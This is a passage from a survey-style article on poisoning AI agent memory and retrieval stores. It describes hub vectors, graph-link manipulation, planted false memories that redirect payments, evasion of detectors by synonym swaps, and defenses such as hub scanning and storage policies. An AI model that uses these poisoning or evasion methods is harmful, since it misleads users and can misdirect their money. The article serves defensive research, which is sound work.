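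To reach the top ten, however, a vector must score higher than all but nine of the other entries, not just higher than the average one, and that gets harder as the store grows. Suppose a question's similarities to the entries follow a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.06. A hub at 0.50 would rank above the best of 1,000 entries, which will typically score about 0.44, but below the best of a million, which will score about 0.54. Real entries about the question's subject would score higher still.

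Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real embeddings, where a single centre lost its advantage as the collection grew. They therefore divided the collection into thousands of groups of similar texts and planted vectors at the centre of each. Each planted vector then only has to be nearer to a question than the few hundred or few thousand entries around it. In practice, these centres are nearly empty, so few entries are as close to a question that lands there.

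### How well the Black-Hole Attack worked

When planted vectors equalled about 1% of the collection, a single centre gave them around 30% of the top-10 places. Li and colleagues say that one centre per group raised this to roughly 80%, but their own detailed results support that figure only for the most favourable cases. Across three datasets, three encoders and four types of search index, the share ran from 30% to 81%:

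| Dataset | Planted share of top-10 places | Questions with at least one planted result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65–81% | 87–95% |
| Natural Questions | 46–59% | 69–81% |
| MS MARCO | 30–58% | 46–75% |

One percent can also be a lot of vectors. HotpotQA's collection has 5.2 million texts, so the attacker plants about 52,000. When only 0.1% were planted, their share of places in one set of tests fell from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 15% on MS MARCO.

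In these tests the attacker could export the whole collection. Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't see the collection but knows which encoder it uses. This attacker embeds questions from public datasets, groups them by similarity and plants vectors at the centres of the groups. On 10 of 14 datasets, planted vectors took more than 30% of the top-10 places, and on one they took 98%. For several datasets this worked better than using the collection itself, because real questions resemble other questions more than documents.

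The attack had little effect on the other four datasets (SCIDOCS, Quora, TREC-COVID and ArguAna), where the questions lie close to the documents and so have near neighbours that a hub can't easily outrank. In Quora, the documents are themselves questions. An agent also compares like with like when it recalls past requests by their similarity to the new one, as MINJA's targets do. It might therefore resist hubs fairly well and still be easy to poison with a targeted entry.

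A hub may turn up for thousands of questions, but a single text cannot contain a plausible false answer to each of them. It is more likely to crowd out useful evidence, unless it carries an instruction that applies whatever the user asks. When Li and colleagues attacked a complete question-answering system, its F1 score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder question set. These losses are serious, but a user might notice them.

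### Planting a vector or planting a text

Li and colleagues insert their vectors directly into the database and attach text to them afterwards. The text can be anything, because nothing checks that it matches the vector. This attack is realistic when someone downloads a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings. In three such datasets, planted vectors took 71 to 76% of the top-10 places.

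Mem0 and A-mem compute their own embeddings, so an attacker who can only supply text must find words that the encoder maps near a hub. Most points in an embedding space don't correspond to any sentence a person would write.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, measured how much is lost when an ideal hub vector is converted into text. They used a program to search for text whose embedding was as close as possible to that vector. The results had an average cosine similarity of 0.864 to it, which is fairly close, but they were meaningless strings of valid word fragments. A memory system's own processing would also interfere with such text. Mem0 would have no facts to extract from it, and A-mem would add keywords and a description that move its embedding away from the attacker's target.

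Ordinary text can also act as a hub, though a much weaker one. Pathak and Sharma examined the 1% of documents in a collection of 100,000 that turned up most often without any attack. The typical one would enter the top ten for about 0.1% of their test queries, compared with up to 21% for raw vectors that they optimised to dominate a single topic.

This gap matters for judging Root's 2026 master's thesis, *Hub-based memory poisoning*, which tests hubs on agent memory itself. Root assumes an attacker who knows the stored conversations and the type of memory system but not the coming questions. The attack selects conversations that lie near the store's natural hubs, so that the system keeps retrieving them instead of more useful ones. Root treats raw vectors and realistic text as separate stages and finds the method effective at lowering the agent's overall performance. Of these hub attacks,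 this one is the most relevant to memory stores. It suggests that fluent text can do some harm this way, but it is weaker support for the idea that one planted memory could take over most of an assistant's answers.

If a planted vector doesn't match its text, a system can get rid of it by embedding all its stored texts again with a new encoder. Li and colleagues consider this too demanding to do often, and it may be for a collection of millions. A personal memory store is much smaller. Pathak and Sharma needed 26 milliseconds to embed a document on a laptop, and at that rate 10,000 entries would take under five minutes. But this doesn't help against a false text whose vector does match it, because that text would end up about as near to the same questions as before.

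### Correcting the geometry

If lopsided embeddings cause hubs, correcting the lopsidedness should help. Li and colleagues tested three corrections against their attack with full access to the collection. Without any correction, planted vectors took 53 to 77% of the top-10 places in these tests. They used Recall@10 to measure how well ordinary search still worked.

| Correction | Planted share of top-10 places | Recall@10 |
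|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centring | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Z-score normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each embedding, made the problem worse on all three datasets. The noHub method suppressed the attack on two of them but made the search unusable. Centring, which subtracts the mean from every embedding and then restores its length to 1, gave the best compromise. This makes sense because it removes the overall lean that the formulas above describe. Even so, losing a quarter or more of the search's normal results is a large loss for a system that may never face this attack.

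### Looking for hubs

A developer can also look for items that turn up suspiciously often, without changing the embeddings. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the results. It scores each item by comparing its count with the typical one and checking whether it appears for many unrelated subjects. In two image collections of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs each, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top twenty included all ten. In a collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs were the five highest-scoring items.

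Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary web passages to estimate how many false alarms to expect. Of these, 99.9% scored below about 5. The planted hubs scored 13 to 17, which looks like a comfortable gap, but they came from the smaller collections. Reviewing the top 0.1% of a million passages would still mean reading 1,000 texts.

Planted hubs that target one topic are harder to catch. When Habler and colleagues put ten of them in a collection with 15 harmless hubs that appeared for every subject, the harmless ones filled the review list and the scan found none of the ten. Scanning with queries from the targeted topic found all ten, but someone has to think to scan that topic.

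The choice of sample queries can decide whether detection works. Li and colleagues tested a simple detector that used stored texts as its queries and deleted anything that came up more than twice as often as the median. Against the attacker who had copied the collection, it cut the planted share from 77% to 7% on HotpotQA while keeping about 95% of normal search quality. Against the attacker who had used public questions, it only reduced the share from 93% to 92%, because those hubs lie near questions rather than near the stored texts the detector used as queries.

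Periodic scans leave a gap between the moment a hub enters the store and the next scan. Pathak and Sharma therefore check each text as it arrives. For every test query, their system keeps the score of the tenth-best entry, which is the score that a new text must beat to enter the top ten. The fraction of queries for which it would do so is its hub score:

h(d) = (number of test queries whose top ten the text d would enter) / (number of test queries)

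The system checks each text against 5,571 test queries and holds it back if it would enter the top ten for more than about four of them. This caught every raw-vector hub at the attack strength Pathak and Sharma had chosen in advance. It also caught an average of 91% of the hubs they had turned into text, with a low of 79% in one of five runs. The check added about 3% to the time to store a document. It also held back about 1% of ordinary documents, including 86% of the natural hubs, which score like planted ones. Pathak and Sharma conclude that a system must decide those cases by checking where the text came from.

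Unlike Habler and colleagues, Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from checking each topic separately. The two results are more compatible than they appear, because Habler's single-topic hubs also had high scores but were left off a short list because other scores were even higher. However, Pathak and Sharma found an exception in a small, isolated medical topic, where a hub could escape both kinds of check. With one of their five encoders, the check also caught only 58% of the single-topic hubs.

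These methods will probably work less well for personal memory stores. With top-10 retrieval from 100,000 documents, the average document comes up for 0.01% of questions, so one that comes up for 20% is easy to spot. In a store of 200 entries, the average entry comes up for 5%. A hub that comes up for 20% would be only four times as common as the average entry, and a good note about the user's job might come up just as often.

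Hub detection also fails to catch a false memory that answers the same question as a true one. A planted memory about Tarn Paper's bank account comes up when someone asks about that account, just as the true one does, and its hub score is as low as any genuine memory's. Pathak and Sharma explicitly exclude attacks on a single question from their study. For an attacker who can guess the question, a hub would take more work than a targeted false memory and be easier to detect.

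### A limit without an attacker

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller and colleagues (2025) showed that using embeddings with a fixed number of dimensions limits which sets of documents a search can return as its top k. This result can look like a proof that similarity search is unsafe.

For example, if each embedding consists of two numbers and has length 1, all embeddings lie on a circle. If four entries A, B, C and D lie around the circle in that order, the two nearest to any question are always neighbours. A search for the two nearest entries can therefore return only four of the six possible pairs. It can never return A and C, or B and D, even if a question needs exactly those two. Embeddings with more numbers allow more combinations, but for any fixed number, a large enough collection will have some combinations that the search can never return.

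This limit causes the search to miss relevant entries even when every entry is true and every user means well. An attacker gains little from it, since getting one planted memory into the top ten for one question doesn't require an unusual combination of results. Removing the limit wouldn't help the defender either, because an encoder with enough dimensions to return every possible set of entries could still give the account ending 9902 the same score as the one ending 4417.

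## Do memories that are searched in another way escape the problem?

If similarity search is the cause of memory poisoning, replacing it should stop most attacks. A developer could instead match keywords, follow links in a graph, have a language model read the store and choose entries, or load every memory without searching.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests recall of the same kinds of planted memory by embeddings, by a language model and with no selection. The attacker prepares a document that, when a user asks the assistant to read it, leads the assistant to save a false memory about that user. Some of these memories concern the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances and are meant to change what the assistant says. Others are standing instructions meant to change how an agent carries out tasks.

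### Letting a model choose

To study recall separately from writing, Pulipaka and colleagues worded planted memories as the models would save them and put them directly into stores of harmless memories. Half of the later requests were related to the attacker's subject.

The embedding search returned the nearest 15 or 5 entries from stores of 40 to 60 entries. The alternative method gave an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the request and the whole store, and the model returned only the entries it classified as useful. The table shows how often each method recalled the planted memory, as a range across the wordings of six models.

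| Later request | Model chooses | Embeddings, k = 15 | Embeddings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related conversation | 90–95% | 97–99% | 90–92% |
| Unrelated conversation | 3–8% | 34–44% | 3–6% |
| Related agent task | 94–98% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated agent task | 13–19% | 99% | 98–99% |

When the request was related to the planted memory, the model recalled it nearly as often as the embedding search did. This isn't surprising, because the model's task was to pick relevant entries, and a false memory about the user's question is relevant. The false twin also works against this method, although a model that reads both versions may detect the conflict.

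For unrelated conversations, the gap at k = 15 comes mostly from the number of entries recalled. Fifteen random picks from a store of 40 to 60 entries would include any given entry 25 to 38% of the time, so the search's rate of 34 to 44% is only slightly above chance. The search returned the planted memory because it had to return 15 entries from a small store, not because the memory was a good match. At k = 5, where chance would give 8 to 13%, the search recalled the planted memory less often than chance and about as rarely as the model did.

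On unrelated agent tasks, by contrast, cutting k to 5 made almost no difference. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to agent requests being close in meaning to the planted instructions. Their test design probably strengthened this effect. They created the unrelated tasks by shuffling requests written for other planted instructions, so each request was still a work task, while the rest of the store held general memories about the user. A planted work instruction may therefore have been the nearest entry to almost any work request. A store full of genuine work notes would have more entries close to those requests.

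Unlike the embedding search, the model could still rule out an instruction about one job as no use for another. So the search method matters here, although the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers enlarged the stores only for the embedding tests. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, since fewer competing entries should have made the model more likely to pick the planted one.

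### How much the extra recall matters

When given the planted memory, the six reader models used it in 0 to 6% of unrelated conversations and 42 to 85% of related ones. In agent tasks, they used it in 6 to 17% of unrelated cases and 60 to 89% of related ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues also estimate how often the whole attack succeeds, from writing the memory to acting on it. For unrelated agent tasks, the highest rate is 27.5% with embedding search and 5% when a model selects the memories. The 27.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, is probably much too high. It is only right if Gemini would use every recalled memory as often as it used those the other model had selected, and that rate is based on only 12 cases, 5 of them successful attacks.

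The test in which the reader received every memory is a better guide, because embedding search almost always recalled the planted memory in these tasks. In that test, the attack succeeded 7% of the time with Gemini and at most 11% with any model. Letting a model choose the memories therefore seems to reduce a risk that was already fairly small.

Having a model choose the memories also has drawbacks. The model has to read the entire store for each request, which takes little compute with 50 entries but a lot with 50,000. It also reads every planted memory, including any text written to influence its choice. The study did not test an attacker who targets this model.

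Setting a minimum similarity might provide some of the benefit without a model. The embedding search always returned k entries, however poor the matches, because the researchers set no minimum. A minimum could keep memories out of unrelated conversations. It would help less in the agent tasks, where the planted memory was among the five nearest entries almost every time.

Lowering k has a similar limit. Retrieving 5 entries instead of 15 reduced recall of the planted memory by only six to nine percentage points for related conversations, and made no difference for related agent tasks. A lower k also leaves less room for true entries, but raising k didn't restore accuracy in *ER-MIA*.

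### Matching words instead of meaning

BM25, the standard method of keyword search, scores an entry by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the score adjusts for the entry's length. In a question about payments to Tarn Paper, "Tarn" would count for much more than "to".

Keyword search could make the Tarn Paper attack easier, because the planted entry would match nearly every word of the question. An encoder may score "invoices settled" and "payments go" as similar, but keyword search does not raise the true entry's score for that similarity.

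Keyword search should be more useful against hubs, because a text whose embedding is near thousands of questions can't contain the distinctive words of all of them unless it is very long.

Many systems search by both keywords and embeddings, and their vulnerability depends heavily on how they combine the results. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked an agent that uses records of past jobs as examples for new ones. The agent takes the top three records from each search and keeps them all, so a planted record needs to rank in the top three of only one search.

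The store held 100 harmless records and 10 planted ones that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks. Over 12 test requests, the agent recalled 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were planted. Planted records made up 9% of the store, so the agent recalled them about five times as often as it would have by chance.

Srivastava and He argue that combining the two lists "significantly strengthens the attack". This is plausible, but they did not run either search alone, so they can't show how much each contributed. The test requests also favoured the attacker, because the researchers wrote them to express the same aims as the planted records. Several openly ask to skip validation or avoid a review, and any search that works should return records about skipping validation in response to a request to do so.

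The result shows that adding keywords doesn't prevent the problem, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into it. The experiment also measured only recall, not how often the agent would have followed the bad advice.

Mem0's redesigned search instead combines keyword and semantic matches into a single score. An entry that scores high on only one of them would be harder to retrieve, but text that restates the user's question would probably score high on both.

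### Following links in a graph

A graph memory links records through the entities they mention. This helps when the answer to a question is spread over several records. It also means a record's rank can depend on what it is linked to as well as what it contains.

*Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several parties write to a store, one party can change which of another's genuine records an agent recalls, without showing the agent any false text. Suppose the bookkeeping store has an accurate note that a different supplier uses the account ending 5530. If someone adds links that connect this note to Tarn Paper, the search may return the note when the owner asks about Tarn Paper's account. The reader model may then pay the wrong supplier, even though every record it receives is true.

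HippoRAG2, one of the systems they attacked, ranks records using Personalized PageRank. This method simulates a walk along the links, starting at the entities in the question. At each step, the walk jumps back to a starting point with probability α and otherwise follows a random link. A record's score π is the share of time the walk spends there.

A new link takes a share of the traffic that leaves its starting entity. If an attacker links each starting entity s to a chosen record with a link of weight W, the record gains approximately

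κ = (1 − α) Σₛ π(s) · W / (W + str(s))

where str(s) is the total weight of the links that s already has. The record enters the top k if its old score plus κ exceeds the score of the lowest-ranked record that made the cut.

In one of the paper's examples, a question has five starting entities. Four have a score of about 0.001 and existing links of total weight 3, while the fifth has a score of 0.012 and links of total weight 20. HippoRAG2 sets α to 0.5. Five links of weight 1 therefore add

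0.5 × (4 × 0.001/4 + 0.012/21) ≈ 0.00079

The wrong record had been only 0.00076 below the cutoff, so it now narrowly takes fifth place. The correct record stays first in this case, and a changed selection doesn't always change the answer.

When the researchers added six links directly to the graph, the selection changed for 32 to 50% of questions, depending on the collection. An attacker who could only submit short passages of text, from which HippoRAG2 extracted the links, still changed the recalled records for 36.5% of 200 questions without any of the attacker's passages appearing among them.

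The harm to answers was much smaller. The text-only attack turned 8 of 140 correct answers wrong. When an agent used the memory to decide who should receive a payment, added links made it misdirect 22 of 499 transfers that it would otherwise have got right. That rate is low, but a business would consider it a serious problem.

### When links can take over a ranking

Fei and colleagues give a test for whether a search is exposed to this attack. A search is exposed if adding links can keep raising a record's score, or if links or a size limit help decide which records the search considers. If links can add only a bounded amount to a score, and content alone decides which records are considered, an attacker can reorder only records whose scores were already close.

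They applied the test to ten selection methods in five products, and the measurements matched all ten predictions. Five of the methods were exposed, and the table includes examples of both exposed and unexposed methods.

| System | What decides the selection | Exposed to added links? |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | A walk along the links | Yes |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | Clusters of linked entities | Yes |
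| Graphiti | How often a fact has been mentioned | Yes |
| Graphiti | Combined embedding and keyword ranks | No |
| Mem0 | Embedding similarity alone | No |

Plain similarity search passes this test because it ignores links, so a developer who replaces it with a graph may gain a new weakness. Similarity search is still vulnerable to planted text, which this attack doesn't use. Switching to a graph doesn't remove that weakness, because HippoRAG2 also starts its walk partly from records whose text matches the question.

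Graphiti can rank a fact higher when more sources mention it, which turned out to be especially risky. Another user could push the needed fact out of the top ten by resubmitting facts that were already in the store. This made 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong. The 66 answers were to questions the researchers had selected because ten resubmissions would be enough to push out the needed fact, which was true of 162 out of 430 questions.

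Graphiti also marks a fact as expired when a newer statement contradicts it. One contradicting remark from another speaker caused the needed fact to be marked as expired in 158 of 187 cases. If the application then searched only unexpired facts, it failed 64% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. As with the old Mem0's editor, the damage happens when the system stores the new remark.

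The paper's remedy is to count a writer's links only where they touch that writer's own records. On a store shared by two speakers, an attack that targeted one wrong record left the right one in the top five for 50% of questions. With the rule, this rose to 59%, about the same as if someone had deleted the attacker's links, and ordinary recall did not suffer. (A simpler defense, dropping any recalled record within two links of a suspicious one, reduced it to 17%, because the attacker had placed the links next to the records the user needed.)

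The rule requires the system to know who wrote each link, and it isn't meant to stop a false record from competing under its own author's name. It is also irrelevant to a store with only one writer, but a private assistant may have more writers than its owner realises, because tools and other people in a conversation count as writers.

### Loading everything

A system with a small store can skip the search and give the reader model every memory each time. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT and OpenClaw work this way. This approach is equivalent to top-k retrieval with k equal to the size of the store, so a planted memory can't displace a true one. The owner's assistant would always receive both of Tarn Paper's account numbers.

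But the attacker no longer has to make the system recall the planted memory, because every session includes it. MemGhost, the single-email attack, targeted OpenClaw.

Cisco security researcher Idan Habler describes another attack, MemoryTrap, in the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. The attack compromised the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One planted memory could spread to later sessions, other users and subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job). Habler says the flaw has since been fixed.

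Habler attributes the danger to the attacker's influence reaching persistent memory and other places that the agent treats as trusted instructions. This explanation doesn't depend on a planted text scoring higher than a true one. The interview is evidence that such an attack was possible, but it gives no success rate. Habler mainly recommends keeping system instructions separate from text that users control, tracking where memories come from and quarantining corrupted ones quickly.

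### The same attack with and without similarity search

For conversations related to the attacker's subject, Pulipaka and colleagues report how often the complete attack succeeded under each kind of recall:

| Reader model | Embeddings (estimated) | Model chooses | Everything loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 58% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 52% | 53% |
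| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71% | 69% | 77% |

The embedding figures are again estimates based on the rate at which readers used memories that a model had selected. Here that rate comes from dozens of cases for each reader, so the estimates are more trustworthy than the one for unrelated agent tasks.

Changing the kind of recall moved the attack's success rate by at most eight percentage points for any reader model, compared with more than 30 for changing the reader model. For Gemini and Kimi, removing the search made the attack slightly more successful.

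This is strong evidence that similarity search is not to blame for attacks on a subject the user is likely to ask about. Replacing it mainly keeps planted memories out of unrelated sessions, and loading every memory also prevents true entries from being crowded out. The study doesn't show how much that second benefit matters, because it reports how often each method recalled the planted memory but not how often each missed a true memory that contradicted it.

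In related agent tasks, the attack succeeded 56 to 70% of the time with four of the five readers, whichever way the system recalled its memories. With the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded 3% of the time under all three recall methods. In 97% of attempts with Sonnet, the planted memory never entered the store. When it did, Sonnet usually recalled and used it, as the other readers did.

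## Can false or harmful entries be stopped before they are stored?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was protected because it rarely saved planted memories. Checking entries before they are stored might give other systems similar protection, but few do this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls validation before storage "the missing gate" and finds that most work relies on filtering at retrieval instead. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts existing checks into scans of the content, tags that record its source, and scores for how unusual it looks.

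### Scanning for instructions

Most content scans come from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The simplest scans look for phrases typical of these attacks. Others use a trained classifier or a language model to judge the text.

A document that tries to make an assistant save a memory contains something for these scans to detect. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several defenses against their own attack of this kind. Telling the assistant to reject such instructions helped, but not reliably across models or against attackers who adapted. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it processes a document, looked more promising. After training on only 125 documents, they ranked a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one more than 95% of the time. They could still raise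 many false alarms, because an assistant reads far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

Karunanidhi measured what each stage of the scan contributes in Aegis, the memory software from the LongMemEval experiment. Aegis first checks the length and format of new text, then looks for secrets such as passwords and card numbers, and then for known injection patterns. In the fourth and last stage, a language model classifies the text if it comes from an untrusted channel or meets certain other conditions. The table shows what the scan flagged as Karunanidhi added each stage, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier. Direct injections address the model openly, while indirect ones arrive in material that an agent reads. The harmless texts are 339 sentences containing words that often appear in attacks.

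| Stages in use | Direct injections flagged | Indirect injections flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Format, secrets | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Format, secrets, patterns | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| All four | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The injection patterns caught no indirect injections. The 62% detection rate came from the secrets detector, which flagged strings that looked like passwords. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone did better than the full screen, flagging 93.2% of indirect injections with the same 3.5% false-alarm rate.

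Two of the rival detectors flagged 42.8% of the harmless sentences. An assistant that used either one to screen entries before storing them would have trouble remembering anything about security or its own settings.

### Why the screen let every false statement through

The 360 planted memories that cut accuracy from 85% to 30% in Karunanidhi's main experiment were false statements that contained no instructions. The four-stage screen had flagged 83.2% of indirect injections, but it blocked none of these memories. Because they arrived through an untrusted channel, the language model should have examined every one.

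A classifier that screens entries before they are stored can learn to recognize instructions, but it can't tell a false statement from a true one by the text alone. If two entries differ only in the account they give for Tarn Paper, nothing in the text shows which is correct, so the classifier has the same problem as a search. A more capable classifier would also need to consult something outside the text.

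This argument is stronger evidence than the experiment, which tested one screen on one kind of false statement. Karunanidhi's tie to the company behind Aegis gives little reason to doubt a score of zero. But Aegis does well in the comparison with rival detectors, so independent researchers should repeat that comparison.

When Karunanidhi loaded the full benchmark's ordinary conversations, the screen rejected 109 of 124,462 exchanges. Most were harmless exchanges about software settings that contained password-like strings. None of the 109 contained an answer to a benchmark question.

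### Agents that save too readily

Many planted memories fall somewhere between an open command and a plain false fact. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases, to cover this range. An agent writes to memory in one of the four ways they identified:

- It follows an explicit instruction to save something.
- It applies a standing policy, such as saving whatever seems relevant.
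- It summarises a session that has grown too long or has ended.
- It turns a finished job into a reusable procedure.

The table shows how often two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, stored the planted memory in tests of six classes of attack.

| How the attack works | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text contains a command to save | 18% | 43% |
| A command takes effect when the user gives a routine "yes" | 68% | 76% |
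| Repetition makes a claim seem important to the summary | 45% | 85% |
| A false fact fits the saving policy | 8% | 65% |
| An invented record describes a successful past job | 32% | 73% |
| A job leads the agent to write a harmful procedure | not applicable | 58% |

On average, OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted memories and Hermes 67%. Once stored, a planted memory influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each class and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

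Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how readily each agent saves and recalls memories. Hermes has a looser saving policy, summarises sooner, and loads its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw recalled memories only when the agent called a search tool, though Pulipaka and colleagues describe it as loading everything, so its version or settings may matter. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two agents, which run on the same model and differ in several ways at once.

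In the same benchmark, the best of four injection detectors was PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to identify attacks. It detected 84% of attacks with visible signs, such as a command or heavy repetition, but 42.5% of those without. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

Detecting 42.5% is still much better than refusing none of 360. This is probably because many of MPBench's quieter attacks describe something dangerous, such as a false company policy about where to enter a password, whereas Karunanidhi's false statements were about everyday matters, such as how many playlists a user has.

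### Stricter rules for saving

Dash and colleagues recommend narrower saving policies. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested three such policies against planted memories that arrive by email or calendar invitation. They used five memory systems, including Mem0 and A-mem, with four language models. Without a defense, the systems stored about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% of the attacks later changed the agent's behaviour. A ChatGPT model that checked for prompt injection detected 85% of the attacks when they were phrased as commands, but only 6% when the same attacks were phrased as polite descriptions.

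The loosest policy asks a model only whether a memory would be useful. The middle policy has the model score four properties from 0 to 1: usefulness u, reliability r, origin o (higher for better-known sources) and type t (1 for an instruction, 0 for a fact). The system saves the memory if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

An instruction from an untrusted sender (o = 0.2) scores 0.8 on the second test and fails, but a fact always scores 0 on that test, whoever sent it. If the model rated Tarn Paper's false account number essential (u = 1) and completely unreliable (r = 0), the first score would be 0.6 and the system would still save the number.

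Under the strictest policy, a model checks each candidate memory against a seven-item list. It rejects the memory outright if it seems likely to cause harm, for example by redirecting messages. Otherwise, it weighs the remaining items, including the source, and a second model then checks whether an attacker has manipulated the first. The policy requires up to two model calls per candidate memory.

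With the ChatGPT and Gemini models, the middle policy still let in at least 70% of the planted memories. The strictest policy let in an average of 15% with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. When Torres and colleagues added a second check at retrieval, overall attack success fell below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama.

The loss of usefulness was small. Torres and colleagues measured it with questions and tasks about a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. In A-mem, the strictest policy or the retrieval check typically lowered the F1 score by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was larger for some combinations. Llama rejected many legitimate memories, and ExpeL, a system that learns from past jobs, did worse as the rules became stricter.

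These averages may hide the most important errors. A genuine notice that a supplier has changed its bank details would redirect a payment just as a fraudulent one would, so a policy that blocks the fraudulent notice may also block the genuine one. The test week included changes such as moved meetings and deadlines, but 32 events are too few to show how often the policy would reject an important update. The attackers also didn't know about the defense, and Torres and colleagues chose its weights by intuition.

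### Storing less

An assistant can also avoid some false memories by not storing certain kinds of information. *DyadMem* (2026) sets four conditions for most long-term memories. Someone must have explicitly stated or confirmed the information, and it must concern the right subject, be likely to change a later answer or action, and be hard to look up elsewhere.

Under the last condition, the bookkeeping assistant wouldn't store Tarn Paper's account number if the number could be looked up in the accounting system. An attacker would then have to change the number in the accounting system, which is probably better protected than the assistant's memory. But this works only for facts that are reliably recorded elsewhere, and the owner's preferences and past decisions often aren't.

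Selecting memories for usefulness is much less effective, since an attacker can make a planted memory look useful. Torres and colleagues' loosest policy admitted about 80% or more of the planted memories with three of the four models. A-MAC, an existing method that also selects for usefulness, admitted 84% on average.

Filtering entries before they are stored can still improve an assistant's ordinary answers. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested this without an attacker, using invented facts that no model could have learned in training. Accuracy was 96.6% with filtering before storage, compared with 80.2% for Self-RAG, which filters after retrieval.

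Rewriting may also block some attacks by accident. Gowda (2026) found in *MEMSAD* that when Mem0's model reworded AgentPoison's planted text before storing it, the search never retrieved that text. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) defeated selective storage in tests reported in a second paper called *MemPoison*.

### Flagging text that is too close to a question

Gowda's main proposal turns the attacker's advantage into a warning sign. Planted text often has to lie unusually near a user's question to be recalled, so the detector compares each new text c with a list H of recent questions:

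s(c) = the highest cosine similarity between c and any question in H

It also calculates this score for a sample of trusted entries and takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It rejects c if

s(c) > μ + κσ

where κ controls how strict the detector is. Gowda mostly used κ = 2. (The version in the experiments averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all the questions.)

Suppose the trusted entries' scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which puts the limit at 0.56. If the owner has asked about Tarn Paper's account before, the detector rejects the planted entry, which scores 0.82, and accepts the true one, which scores 0.50.

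Gowda's gradient-coupling theorem concerns an attacker who tries to get below the detector's limit. Any small shift of the embedding that makes the text look less suspicious also moves it further from the question, because the detector's highest-similarity score is the same quantity that the search uses to rank entries. Both therefore have the same gradient, which is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. The same holds for any detector whose score always rises with that similarity. If a detector's score sometimes falls as similarity rises, an attacker can find changes that make the text both easier to recall and less suspicious.

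But a planted memory can outrank its competitors without a high similarity score. In the example, a planted entry with a score of 0.53 would pass the detector and still outrank the true entry. Gowda's proof guarantees detection only when the planted text scores higher than the nearest trusted entry by more than κσ plus an allowance for calibration error. The proof also requires the targeted question to be in the list already, so it doesn't cover the first time the owner asks it.

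The guarantee can also fail when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. The theorem covers small, continuous shifts of an embedding, but replacing a word is a discrete change, and many encoders place synonyms at almost the same point. Gowda reports that an attacker who knew the detector's settings evaded it in 80 to 100% of cases by replacing about four or five words per text, without reducing retrieval.

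These figures probably overstate how much synonyms help an attacker. The replacements changed similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, which is enough to evade detection only if a text was barely over the limit. Even without synonyms, the detector caught only 40% of MINJA's planted memories in the main tests, 20% of those from another attack, InjecMEM, and none of AgentPoison's. It caught all of AgentPoison's only after Gowda calibrated it with questions that contained the trigger phrase, which a defender wouldn't normally know. Gowda also states that the condition for guaranteed detection still held for MINJA after the replacements, which is hard to reconcile with 80% evasion.

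A combination of other checks caught every planted memory in these tests, with no false alarms. It depends on a watermark, a statistical pattern that the system adds to legitimate entries as it writes them. The system rejects an entry only if the combined score exceeds 0.50, and the other two checks contribute at most 0.50 between them, so it can't reject anything that the watermark check doesn't flag. Gowda acknowledges that the watermark fails when an agent stores text automatically, outside the controlled process, which is how many planted memories get in.

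*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) objects more broadly to anomaly scores, because an attacker can make a planted memory look ordinary or plant so many that they become the norm. The paper also points out that a cryptographic signature proves only which component wrote an entry, not whether the entry is true.

Karunanidhi's false statements were far closer to the questions than the genuine evidence was, so Gowda's detector might have caught them. But that store keeps whole exchanges, including the user's questions, so many genuine exchanges would also be close to earlier questions. The detector would reject those too unless its limit were raised. Neither paper tests this.

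### Comparing new text with old entries

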